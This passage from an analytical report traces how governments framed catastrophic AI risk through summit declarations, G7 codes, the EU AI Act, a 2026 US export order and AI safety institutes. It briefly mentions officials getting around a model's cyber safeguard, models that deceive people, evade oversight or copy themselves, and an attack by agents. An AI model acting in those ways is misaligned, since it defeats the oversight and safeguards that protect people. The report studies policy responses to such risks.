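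There is better evidence that the AI Security Institute's staff didn't adopt their view to please Burnham. On 21 May, about two months before he became prime minister, the institute published a report on how human oversight of AI might weaken. So its concern about oversight, at least, came before he made AI safety a priority for the G20. But he asked the institute to publish the letter, and a prime minister can choose which advice the public sees.

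Burnham kept fairly close to the letter when he spoke to the committee, and read out the directors' statement that they "remain highly uncertain". In the quotation his office prepared for the press, however, he said without qualification that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". Governments that read only the press notice would have received a more confident warning than his advisers wrote.

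He also cited cyberattacks. Woollacott reported that more AI-assisted attacks reached the National Cyber Security Centre, a state agency, in November than in the previous six months combined. The government did not get these figures from AI developers. But they concern people using AI to do harm, so they support a warning about misuse better than one about machines escaping control.

### The American order of June 2026

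The US government went further than Britain by restricting particular models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that it needs a licence for a specific export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the licence requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic then shut off the models for all customers.

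The order seriously harmed Anthropic and its customers. It harmed the government less, though it did give allies a reason to rely less on American companies. The Associated Press reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". A measure like this is good evidence that officials were worried, but it doesn't show what they were worried about.

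Anthropic said it had received no specific details. It understood the government to believe that someone could bypass a safeguard against using Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that officials had themselves found ways around the safeguards. If so, the government had its own evidence and acted on it within days. But the government had not disclosed the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so outsiders could not check the finding.

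The order restricted only foreigners, which suggests that officials were not mainly worried about losing control of AI, since a model that might escape human control would be just as dangerous with American users. The restriction fits better with a fear of foreign hackers or a wish to keep a powerful tool at home. The order may still reflect concern about catastrophe through misuse, because a cyberattack on hospitals or power stations could be catastrophic.

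About two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, 18 days after the order, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic may have fixed the weakness by then, or officials may have decided it was less serious than they had thought. They may also have given way to commercial pressure while still believing the danger was real.

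## Did governments take their wording from companies and from each other?

Outsiders can rarely see how a government reached its view of AI, but they can read the texts it signs and publishes. If two governments use the same long string of words to describe a danger, one probably worked from the other's text, or both worked from a third. Researchers have methods for finding such strings, which they have used mainly on American state laws.

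### How researchers detect copied text

The simplest way to detect copied wording is to count the sequences of, say, ten words that two documents share. Ten words in a row seldom match by accident, but this method would miss copying by a drafter who changed every ninth word.

*Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) used a more tolerant method, the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which comes from molecular biology and was designed to match genetic sequences. It lines up two texts and finds the pair of passages with the highest score. Matching words add points, mismatches and gaps subtract them, and the researcher sets the amounts. Suppose a match adds 2 points and a mismatch subtracts 1. If two bills share a twelve-word clause except for one word in the middle, the clause scores 11 × 2 − 1 = 21, although the longest exact match is only six words.

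Bills also share a lot of text that has nothing to do with policy, such as the standard wording used to enact a law. Linder and colleagues therefore compared each matched passage with 1,000 others chosen at random and reduced its score in proportion to its average similarity to them. A passage with a raw score of 100 keeps 90 points if that average is 0.1, and 40 if it is 0.6. The adjustment also reduces the weight of standard legal definitions.

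They applied the method to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. Among some 225 million pairs of bills, the median score was 18, and about 43,000 pairs scored above 1,000. To test whether the scores reflected influence, they used an existing map of which states had tended to adopt policies after which others. The expected score was 46% higher where the map linked two states. The map is based on when states adopted policies, not on wording, so the two kinds of evidence support each other. But neither rules out a shared source, such as an interest group that sends the same draft to both states. Garrett and Jansa addressed this by comparing bills both with each other and with interest groups' model bills.

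### Copying in AI policy

*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI guidance that 35 states and Puerto Rico had issued for schools with a template from the non-profit TeachAI. It found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases. That figure exaggerates the borrowing because the phrases overlap, so a copied passage of 100 words counts as 91 phrases. But Wyoming used the template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. The states cited one another 61 times, though in only eight cases did one explicitly adopt another's work. Their priorities had almost no relation to their demographics, spending or politics, which is a little surprising if each department was responding to its own circumstances.

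Model bills have had less success in legislatures. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, searched 1,804 state and federal AI bills for text from three model bills. The human resources company Workday had reportedly written one, and the other two came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the American Legislative Exchange Council. At most 25 bills were highly similar to a model, meaning that at least ten of the model's sentences had a close match in the bill. The threshold affects the count. A Connecticut bill that journalists had earlier linked to Workday's model fell below it, and an Oklahoma bill they had missed met it. The study covered only three model bills, so it doesn't show how often legislators copied from other sources.

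In a 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim looked for similar text in more than 600 US state AI bills. Much of the similarity came from legislators reintroducing a bill in the same state. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference summary that appears to use the same data, reports that copying between states was rare and mostly involved definitions.

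International statements about catastrophic risk are probably more like the school guidance than the bills, because the statements and the guidance are both non-binding and officials wrote both quickly about an unfamiliar subject. However, nobody appears to have published a measurement of text reuse across the main international texts on AI risk, so any comparison has to be done by hand.

### What shared wording can show

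Shared wording is good evidence of contact, but it may not show who borrowed from whom. On 21 July 2023 the White House published a set of voluntary promises by AI companies, including one to support AI that could help with climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats. Five days later, 23 consecutive words of that promise also appeared in an announcement of a new industry body by four of those companies. The dates suggest that the four copied the White House, but someone at one of the companies may have written the sentence originally, since all four had made the promises.

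A government that repeats another's wording may still have checked the claim itself. An official might investigate a danger for months and then keep an ally's description of it because the description is accurate. A minister who accepts an executive's opinion in a private meeting, on the other hand, may express it in new words, and comparing the texts would not reveal the influence. Copied text is therefore a reason not to count two statements as separate judgments, but different text is only weak evidence that they are separate.

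### Where "frontier AI" came from

The British government announced on 7 June 2023 that its summit would consider risks from "frontier systems". The term became more prominent over the following months.

| Date in 2023 | Use of the term |
|---|---|
| 7 June | British announcement of the summit |
| 6 July | Paper on regulating frontier AI |
| 21 July | White House voluntary commitments |
| 26 July | Launch of the Frontier Model Forum |
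| 7 September | Britain renames its taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 27 October | British policy paper on frontier AI safety |
| 1 November | Bletchley summit opens |

The July paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), had 24 authors, who listed 22 affiliations, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Brookings Institution, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and several universities. Jade Leung, later chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, was among the first six authors. The British government can't have taken the word from this paper, because ministers had used it a month earlier, but the people who developed the idea moved between companies, research centres and the state.

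Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023). Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the joint announcement, defined frontier models as large models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Read strictly, this covered only models that did not exist yet. The British definition that October had the same two parts, but it also included models that only matched the most advanced ones.

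Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* reported that the summit's use of "frontier AI" echoed the Forum's name, and that many critics thought the industry had too much influence over the event. The June announcement suggests that the government didn't take the term from the Forum, but it doesn't weaken the critics' broader concern, because ministers had met three of the companies in May. The choice of term also affects which problems seem to belong on the agenda. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who attended the summit, complained that discussion of risks from "frontier models" left out harm to the workers who label data for AI.

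### From the White House to the G7

The seven companies that made the July commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). They promised to have people attack their new models to find weaknesses, a practice called *red-teaming*. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists five dangers that the companies would give "significant attention", but it doesn't show whether officials or companies drafted the list.

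The G7 had started its own talks on advanced AI at its Hiroshima summit in May. On 30 October its leaders announced a voluntary code for developers, according to the National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023). The code, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, lists seven dangers.

| Danger | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 |
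|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Lower barriers to biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Adds nuclear weapons and a mention of "non-state actors" |
| Cyberattack | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, with a reminder that these abilities can also help defenders | Adds "offensive" and changes "aid" to "enable" |
| Use of tools | Effects of tool use, including control of physical systems | Adds health, safety and interference with critical infrastructure |
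| Self-replication | Models making copies of themselves | Adds models "training other models" |
| Harm to society | Bias and discrimination | Adds harm to individuals and communities, and breaches of the law, including on privacy |
| Democracy and rights | No entry | Disinformation and other threats to democratic values and human rights |
| Chain reactions | No entry | One event leading to others that affect a whole city, field of activity or community |

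All five White House items reappear in the G7 document in the same order. Of their 95 words, 86 recur in sequence in the matching G7 items. The cyber item is the closest match, with 37 of its 38 words unchanged. It would get 73 points (37 × 2 − 1) under the scoring used above. Outside the list, the two documents share a run of 20 words about protecting trade secrets from insiders.

So the G7's drafters almost certainly worked from the White House text or an earlier draft of it. The White House had announced in July that it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa also describe the code as building on G7 members' existing policies. This resembles the softer kind of pressure that Simmons and colleagues describe, in which a powerful country moves first.

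The G7 list is about twice as long as the original, so somebody read the original closely enough to revise it. The additions about privacy and data protection look European, though the code doesn't record who proposed them. The drafters kept all five dangers. They may have found all five convincing, or each delegation may have found it easier to add its own concern than to argue against an American one. They also weakened the instruction by asking developers to devote attention to the dangers "as appropriate".

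The self-replication item in the G7 text came from promises that seven American companies had made three months earlier, but some readers took the text for a fresh judgment by world leaders. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* called the lines on weapons and self-replication a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI might threaten humanity's existence. However, asking a developer to test for a danger doesn't imply that the danger is likely.

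Three days before the G7 announcement, the British government published the safety policies of the seven companies that had made promises to the White House. According to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the government had asked the companies to cover nine areas. Six correspond to White House commitments, including red-teaming, protecting models from theft and labelling AI-generated content. Most of the wording is new, so a text-alignment algorithm would find much less matching text here than in the G7 code.

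Some newer methods compare meaning as well as words. *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment* (2026), for example, compares universities' AI policies using *sentence embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for sentences with similar meanings. Such a method might detect the British overlap, but it would be worse at distinguishing borrowing from coincidence, because two officials can have the same obvious idea independently.

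### Into Seoul and European law

The list of dangers doesn't appear in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company instead promised to set its own thresholds for when severe risks would be "intolerable" without safeguards. But the document's summary of good practice clearly follows the White House text, going through its eight commitments in order, from red-teaming to using AI on the world's greatest challenges.

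The EU put the G7 list into Recital 110 of its AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble. The recital has all seven dangers in the same order and credits "international approaches" for them. It also repeats the G7's mistake of leaving out the comma in the White House's phrase "design, acquisition". Scholars who compare manuscripts regard shared mistakes as especially good evidence of copying, because two writers are unlikely to make the same one separately.

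The EU's code of practice of July 2025 changed the list much more. It requires developers who sign it to assess four risks in their most powerful models: loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Self-replication became one of several possible causes of loss of control. Bias is no longer a separate item on the compulsory list, although developers must still consider risks to fundamental rights. The experts who wrote the code therefore made choices of their own, giving loss of control more prominence than either the White House or the G7 had.

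The White House, the G7 and the AI Act all used the same list, so they are not three separate findings that self-replication deserves attention. The 2025 code deserves somewhat more weight because its drafters reorganised the list, but they started from a law that already contained it.

### The need for common terms

Much of this overlap has an innocent explanation. If seven governments each defined self-replication differently, a company might have to run seven tests, and officials could not easily compare the results. The G7 code encourages common technical standards. Some of the vocabulary is also much older than the debate about AI. Armed forces and emergency planners had long grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together, so the G7 may simply have been adopting the usual phrase when it changed the weapons item.

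This explains shared terms better than shared sentences. The reminder that cyber abilities can also help defenders is an observation, not a definition, and the G7 could have worded it in many other ways. The G7 most likely kept the American sentence because it was already there and nobody objected. Diplomatic texts are often written this way, but the shared sentence doesn't show how carefully the other six governments considered the danger.

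Governments can also share a draft and still make their own decisions. Illinois passed an AI safety law in July 2026 that appears to be one of three intentionally coordinated laws, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). But Illinois is the only American jurisdiction that requires AI developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices.

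## What does a country's signature on a summit declaration show?

A government may sign a summit declaration without having edited any of it, unlike the G7 governments that took a list of dangers from the White House in 2023 and edited it first. The host's officials usually write a draft, and other governments' representatives ask for changes. If somebody objects to a passage, the drafters make it more general until everyone can accept it. How much a signature reveals about a government's view of catastrophic risk depends on the final wording and on how awkward it would have been to refuse.

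### How officials write a declaration

Governments rarely publish their drafts, but EU documents record part of the drafting of the declaration for the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi. A notice of 15 January, listed in the Austrian Parliament's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026), announced that the European Commission would begin talks on a text. On 10 February, eight days before the summit, EU officials sent member states a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The final version, in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), differs from that draft only in spelling, grammar, punctuation and the list of countries, which the draft gave as "A", "B" and "C".

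Since this draft was a revision, some governments had probably negotiated earlier versions. But any government that joined in the last week accepted a finished text. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), India's government then delayed publication by a day to collect as many signatures as possible.

The EU's vote to endorse the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris, took less than two days. Member states began voting on 5 February 2025 and had all agreed by 7.09 the next evening, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). Only Italy added a comment, saying it wanted more details about a proposed platform for public interest AI before deciding whether to join. The diplomats may have seen earlier drafts, but the vote doesn't show that their governments reviewed the evidence.

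Less is known about the drafting of the Bletchley Declaration. Clifford, who had helped negotiate it for Sunak, declined to describe the talks to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, but he said that the meaning of "frontier AI" had been contentious beforehand and that Britain "obviously had to keep the declaration relatively high-level". He said this while explaining why it was important to include China despite its well-known disagreements with Britain and the United States.

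The host's influence is visible in the text. The declaration's definition of frontier AI closely follows the one in Britain's own papers from October 2023, but adds a mention of narrow systems that could cause harm. The signatories also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, a term from the title of Britain's March 2023 white paper. Britain had published its objectives for the summit on 4 September, two months before the delegates met. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), one objective was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI "and the need for action".

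Clifford named three subjects on which big questions remained, and the drafters handled each differently. One was whether developers should release powerful models for anyone to download and change, which the declaration doesn't mention. Another was whether bias and unequal economic effects count as safety issues. The drafters listed fairness, privacy, ethics and many other concerns, and called them all "critically important". The last was the concentration of AI development in a few countries. The declaration uses the word "inclusive" six times but offers no remedy for that concentration.

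Britain left the more intrusive subject, testing models before release, to a smaller group. On the second day, the G7 countries and a few others, including Singapore, South Korea and Australia, agreed with companies on such testing. Britain did not invite China to that session. Clifford said this had always been the plan, because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets. Leaving testing to the smaller group gave the 28 countries less to disagree about.

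### What the Bletchley text commits anyone to

When the MP Dawn Butler asked whether the declaration was binding, Clifford said that it was "not a treaty" and created no formal obligations. He called it "the sense of the countries".

The key sentence begins, "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and gives the models' most significant capabilities as the source of this potential. It includes no probability or date. Elsewhere in the UK government's published text, the signatories say what they themselves affirm or intend, mostly with the verbs below.

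| Verb | What the signatories attached to it | What it requires of a government |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm | AI should be safe, understanding the risks is urgent, and frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" | Nothing specific |
| Recognise | Countries should consider a proportionate approach that favours innovation | Nothing specific |
| Encourage | Developers and others should be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities | Nothing, because the request is to others |
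| Resolve | To cooperate, support a research network and keep talking | Some participation, at a level each government chooses |

The declaration's strongest verb, "resolve", appears four times, each time in a promise to cooperate in some way. A government could keep every promise in the text without restricting any AI model. The drafters also wrote "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, once to qualify the promise to act on frontier risks.

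All 28 countries that attended signed, so the signatures don't show which governments were convinced and which were being polite. Unconvinced governments had little reason to refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that a convinced government would sign with probability 0.98 and an unconvinced one with probability 0.9. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that a government was convinced should raise that estimate only to 52% after seeing it sign. A refusal would have been more informative, lowering the estimate to about 17%.

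### Four summits under different hosts

If governments signed because they had reached a settled assessment of the risk, they should have kept endorsing similar statements, whoever hosted the next summit. The table compares the four main summits. The Australian government published the Seoul texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement.

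| Summit | Host's aim | Treatment of catastrophic risk | Who signed | Who did not, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Agreement on the risks of frontier AI | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU | Every country that attended signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity together | Ministers described "severe risks" from weapons and from models that evade human oversight | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Brazil, China and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, are missing from both lists |
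| Paris, February 2025 | AI that serves the public, with attention to jobs, energy and poorer countries | None, though the text praises the two earlier summits | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Britain wanted more on governance and national security; the United States gave no formal reasons |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access to AI and its benefits | None; the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Nigeria and Türkiye, which had signed at Bletchley, are missing |

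Twenty-one countries, among them China, France, Germany, India and Japan, signed the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. The first was about catastrophic harm, the second named only risks to the reliability of information, and the third didn't mention risk. The change of host explains why they signed all three better than independent reassessment does, since 21 governments are unlikely to have reassessed the danger twice in 27 months and reached the same new conclusion each time.

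The number of signatories also grew as the warnings disappeared. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* reports a later total of 91 countries and organisations. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the news agency AFP that such wide endorsement, "especially from the US", showed that the AI industry approved of the agenda. Some of the growth may simply be due to later hosts inviting more countries, but a long list of signatories can be a sign that the text contained little to object to.

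The emphasis depended only partly on the host. In Seoul, ministers were more specific about loss of control than they had been at Bletchley, mentioning models that deceive people, get around safeguards or copy themselves without permission. South Korea may have wanted this as much as Britain did, but Britain co-chaired the summit, so it's impossible to tell from the text how much each country wanted it.

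The political climate changed along with the hosts, which makes the hosts' influence harder to isolate. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, and the United States might have rejected a strong warning wherever the meeting took place. Canada, however, hosted the G7 leaders both at Charlevoix in 2018 and at Kananaskis in 2025. The G7 Research Group, at the University of Toronto, found that the 2025 statement deliberately moved from AI's risks to its rewards. Only eight of the statement's commitments, about one in six, recognised any risk. So the emphasis could also change when the host country stayed the same, although Canada had a new prime minister by then.

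### Why Britain and the United States refused in Paris

Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement is puzzling because the government said it agreed with much of it. A government spokesperson told the BBC that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address harder questions of national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Five months later, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found it hard to tell exactly what the government disagreed with.

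The United States did not formally explain why it refused to sign. Its vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked excessive regulation and a preoccupation with safety in his speech in Paris. The Law Gazette concluded that the two countries had apparently refused for opposite reasons, Britain because the text was too weak and the United States because it disliked attempts to regulate. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, John Tasioulas attributed Britain's refusal partly to its alignment with the United States. Downing Street denied this.

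Britain and the United States both signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, which casts some doubt on Britain's official explanation for not signing in Paris. The declaration has even less on global governance than the Paris statement and nothing on national security, only a general paragraph about secure AI. This fits the idea that Britain followed its ally, but two summits are not much evidence. Ministers may also have decided that not signing in Paris had gained them nothing.

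The American signature in New Delhi is even harder to treat as a statement of belief. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reported that the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". The declaration came out the next day with the United States among its signatories. The signature didn't necessarily contradict Kratsios's statement, because almost everything in the declaration is voluntary.

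### Is silence a retraction?

One reply to the host test is that each summit had its own subject, so a government that signed India's text about access to AI needn't have changed its mind about catastrophe. Some evidence supports this. The governments in Paris called Bletchley and Seoul "essential" to cooperation on safety. New Zealand joined the Bletchley text nearly a year after the summit, and all the original signatories, including the United States, were still on the list when British officials updated it two days after the Paris summit. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* adds that people in New Delhi still discussed safety.

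Whether a declaration mentions a risk depends mostly on who chose the summit's subject. Leaving a risk out is therefore little evidence of what a government believes, and so is including it at the host's request. The omission in the later texts does not amount to a finding that the danger had passed.

The summits' subject also changed. According to TIME, governments originally intended the summits for coordinating against threats from advanced AI. Clifford told MPs that the theme of later summits would be "for the hosts", but that South Korea and France had accepted the idea of an AI safety summit. France then held an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. A government that considered catastrophe urgent could have insisted on a sentence about it. Some may have tried in private, but the declaration that 58 countries signed in Paris had no such sentence.

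### When signatures do predict behaviour

Political scientists have asked whether states keep agreements because they signed them, or sign agreements that require what they already planned to do. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), argued that states often comply because an agreement requires little. Jana von Stein, in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), studied a commitment by members of the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments. She found that the countries that made the commitment already differed from those that didn't. A signature can therefore be a good guide to behaviour without causing it, provided that signing is onerous enough to deter states that are unwilling to comply. Signing the New Delhi declaration was not onerous enough to do this.

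A text can matter without being legally binding. In 1987 the countries around the North Sea set a non-binding goal of roughly halving their discharges of several pollutants by 1995. Because the goal had a number and a date, anyone could check whether it had been met. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998), edited by David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff, reports that governments accepted ambitious goals like this partly because they weren't binding, and that regular reviews then put pressure on governments that fell behind.

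The AI declarations contain few promises of this kind. At Bletchley, governments made two that were easy to check, to produce a scientific report and to hold another summit, and they kept both. In Seoul, ministers said they would work on thresholds at which the risks from a model would be severe, and that they aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement doesn't mention thresholds. Officials may have written proposals that they never published, but anyone who relied on the Seoul signatures would have expected some public result.

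The G7 has come closer to a system of review, but only for companies. Developers can report publicly on how they follow the Hiroshima code. Nineteen organisations took part in the first round, in April 2025, and 31 in October 2026. Participation is voluntary, so the reports cover only the organisations that choose to take part, and they don't show whether the governments behind the code have acted.

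### The return of risk language in 2026

France chaired the G7 throughout 2026, so texts from the same host can be compared. On 29 May the G7 (2026) digital ministers issued a declaration with a section called "Promoting Secure AI". They listed design flaws, weak cybersecurity and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but did not mention loss of control. The UK government nevertheless listed "AI safety" among the commitments when it published the text in its *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026). Governments can apparently describe a shared text in the terms they prefer.

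The leaders met at Evian on 15–17 June. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei attended the talks on the last day, according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026). Chan gave the theme of the working lunch as the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI, and noted that the heads of six smaller AI companies were also attending. According to Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), G7 leaders had met company representatives in a formal session of this kind only once before in 52 years. France also hosted that session, with internet executives in 2011.

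If the companies wanted the leaders to warn of catastrophe, they had little success. The leaders' statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada's office, has one paragraph on AI among pages on growth, trade and energy. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss "emerging opportunities and potential risks", including those to the financial sector, and asked a group of cyber experts to share more information. Altman had gone further at the summit. Newsday (2026) reported that he called for an "international forum" to draw up guardrails and said that safety should not be left to technology companies.

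The Europeans also wanted access to American models. The United States had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models days earlier, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued at the lunch that sharing the best models was in the "mutual interest" of both sides (The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026)). The G7 Research Group (2026) described the session as about access to frontier models and threats from cyberterrorism. A government that needs American models has reason to sound responsible about AI and to avoid upsetting the country that controls them.

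The digital ministers met online again on 20 October, and this time the chair's statement mentioned loss of control. It distinguished misuse from unintended AI behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, according to a Japanese news report, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (Akinai, 2026). The ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release, and the option of a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had said in September that he was talking to his counterparts about an organisation for AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

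| 2026 text | Part played by companies | Dangers named |
|---|---|---|
| G7 digital ministers, 29 May | Business groups contributed to the wider process | Design flaws, weak cybersecurity and misuse |
| G7 leaders, June | Company heads joined the leaders for lunch | "Potential risks", including to finance |
| G7 digital ministers' chair, 20 October | No companies among the listed participants | Misuse, weak cybersecurity and loss of control |
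| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine companies signed alongside nine leaders | Loss of control, among others |

Because France chaired both meetings, a change of host can't explain the difference between May and October. France had also hosted the 2025 summit, whose statement left out catastrophic risk, so the French government's emphasis seems to have changed.

The companies' access to leaders doesn't explain the change well on its own either. The leaders wrote very little about risk when the executives were present, and the ministers wrote more four months later without them. The lunch may have had a delayed effect, though, and officials meet companies in many other settings. In November the companies themselves signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). It opens with a shared interest in AI that is safe but also "widely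 available to all", which suits firms that sell it.

New evidence fits the timing better. Between the two meetings came the attack by OpenAI's agents in July and the September call for control of frontier AI, which cited incidents of this kind. The October statement was concerned with unintended behaviour that leads to a loss of control, which closely matches what had happened. But much of what governments knew about it came from companies, and the ministers may have been responding to the September call as much as to the incidents themselves.

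The May text was a declaration by all the ministers, while the October text was a statement by the chair, who usually has more freedom in summarising a discussion. Akinai's account attributes the recognition that the risks and opportunities were "essentially global" to the French presidency alone. It is therefore unclear whether all seven governments had become more worried about loss of control or whether France had found a way to write about it without everyone's agreement.

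In 2027 the United States will chair the G7 and Britain will chair the G20, where Burnham wants a compact on keeping humans in control of AI. All seven G7 countries belong to the G20, so the same governments will negotiate under two very different hosts. If they endorse a warning about loss of control at both summits, it will be harder to attribute their signatures to the host. If the warning appears only in the G20 declaration, that will suggest the host has a lot of influence, especially since Britain will also have to persuade China and Russia.

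## Why did so many countries found AI safety institutes so quickly?

Founding an AI safety institute takes more commitment than signing a declaration, because a government has to fund and staff it. Yet ten jurisdictions had launched one by the Paris summit of February 2025, fifteen months after Bletchley, according to the Carnegie Endowment study *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). If most of these governments copied the idea, the number of institutes is weak evidence of how many had looked into the risk.

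The table lists ten bodies roughly in the order they took on the role. Many of the funding figures come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief by CFG, a European think tank. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the fullest study of the early institutes, also took most of its figures from CFG, so the two sources don't independently confirm each other.

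| Body | Took on the role | Known funding | Staff and structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | £100 million at first, then about £50 million a year | New body with over 100 staff by 2025 |
| United States | November 2023 | $10 million for 2024–25 | New body with about a dozen staff in 2024 |
| Japan | February 2024 | Unclear | New body under a government technology agency |
| Singapore | May 2024 | $37 million in 2022, for the original centre | Existing research centre |
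| EU | 2024 | €46.5 million to set up | AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act |
| France | July 2024 | Unclear | Evaluation centre run by two existing institutes, then a wider network from January 2025 |
| Canada | By November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Several existing organisations |
| South Korea | By November 2024 | No details by September 2024 | No details by September 2024 |
| India | January 2025 | Unclear | Several existing organisations |
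| China | February 2025 | Apparently no budget of its own | Coalition with no apparent staff of its own |

Of the six bodies that CFG compared in detail, only the EU's AI Office had regulatory powers. The others could test a model if its developer agreed, but could not stop its release.

### A shared design

Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave". All three were technical bodies inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. They concentrated on evaluations, which test what an AI model can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also did research, helped develop standards and worked with other governments. Araujo and colleagues think this might be the first approach to AI governance that different governments adopted in a similar form. They don't try to explain why, but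 they note that the British process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced all three institutes.

They also expected a second wave that would give more weight to innovation and might appeal to developing countries. That was a good prediction. According to Singer and colleagues, neither France nor India mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control when announcing their institutes in January 2025. Both countries, like Canada, divided the work among existing organisations.

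By late 2026 the first wave of institutes no longer shared a single design. The American institute had a new mission and its third name, while the British one had become much larger than the rest. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to found an institute too. Four German cities were competing to host it.

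### Copying

If governments were copying for appearance's sake, some would probably give the new role to an existing body without changing it much. Singapore and the EU both did something like this. Singapore founded its Digital Trust Centre in 2022 and designated it as the country's AI safety institute two years later. The European Commission designed the AI Office to carry out the AI Act, and gave it the duties of a safety institute only when governments announced an international network of such institutes.

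CFG concluded that the AI Office was "not an AI Safety Institute". More than 100 days after its launch, the office had no chief scientist and no head for its safety unit. The British taskforce had published a progress report and recruited well-known researchers within 81 days. Singapore gave the role to an existing centre, which had tested a frontier model for weaknesses by September 2024. Giving an existing body a new role is a sign of copying, but it doesn't prove that the body can't do the work.

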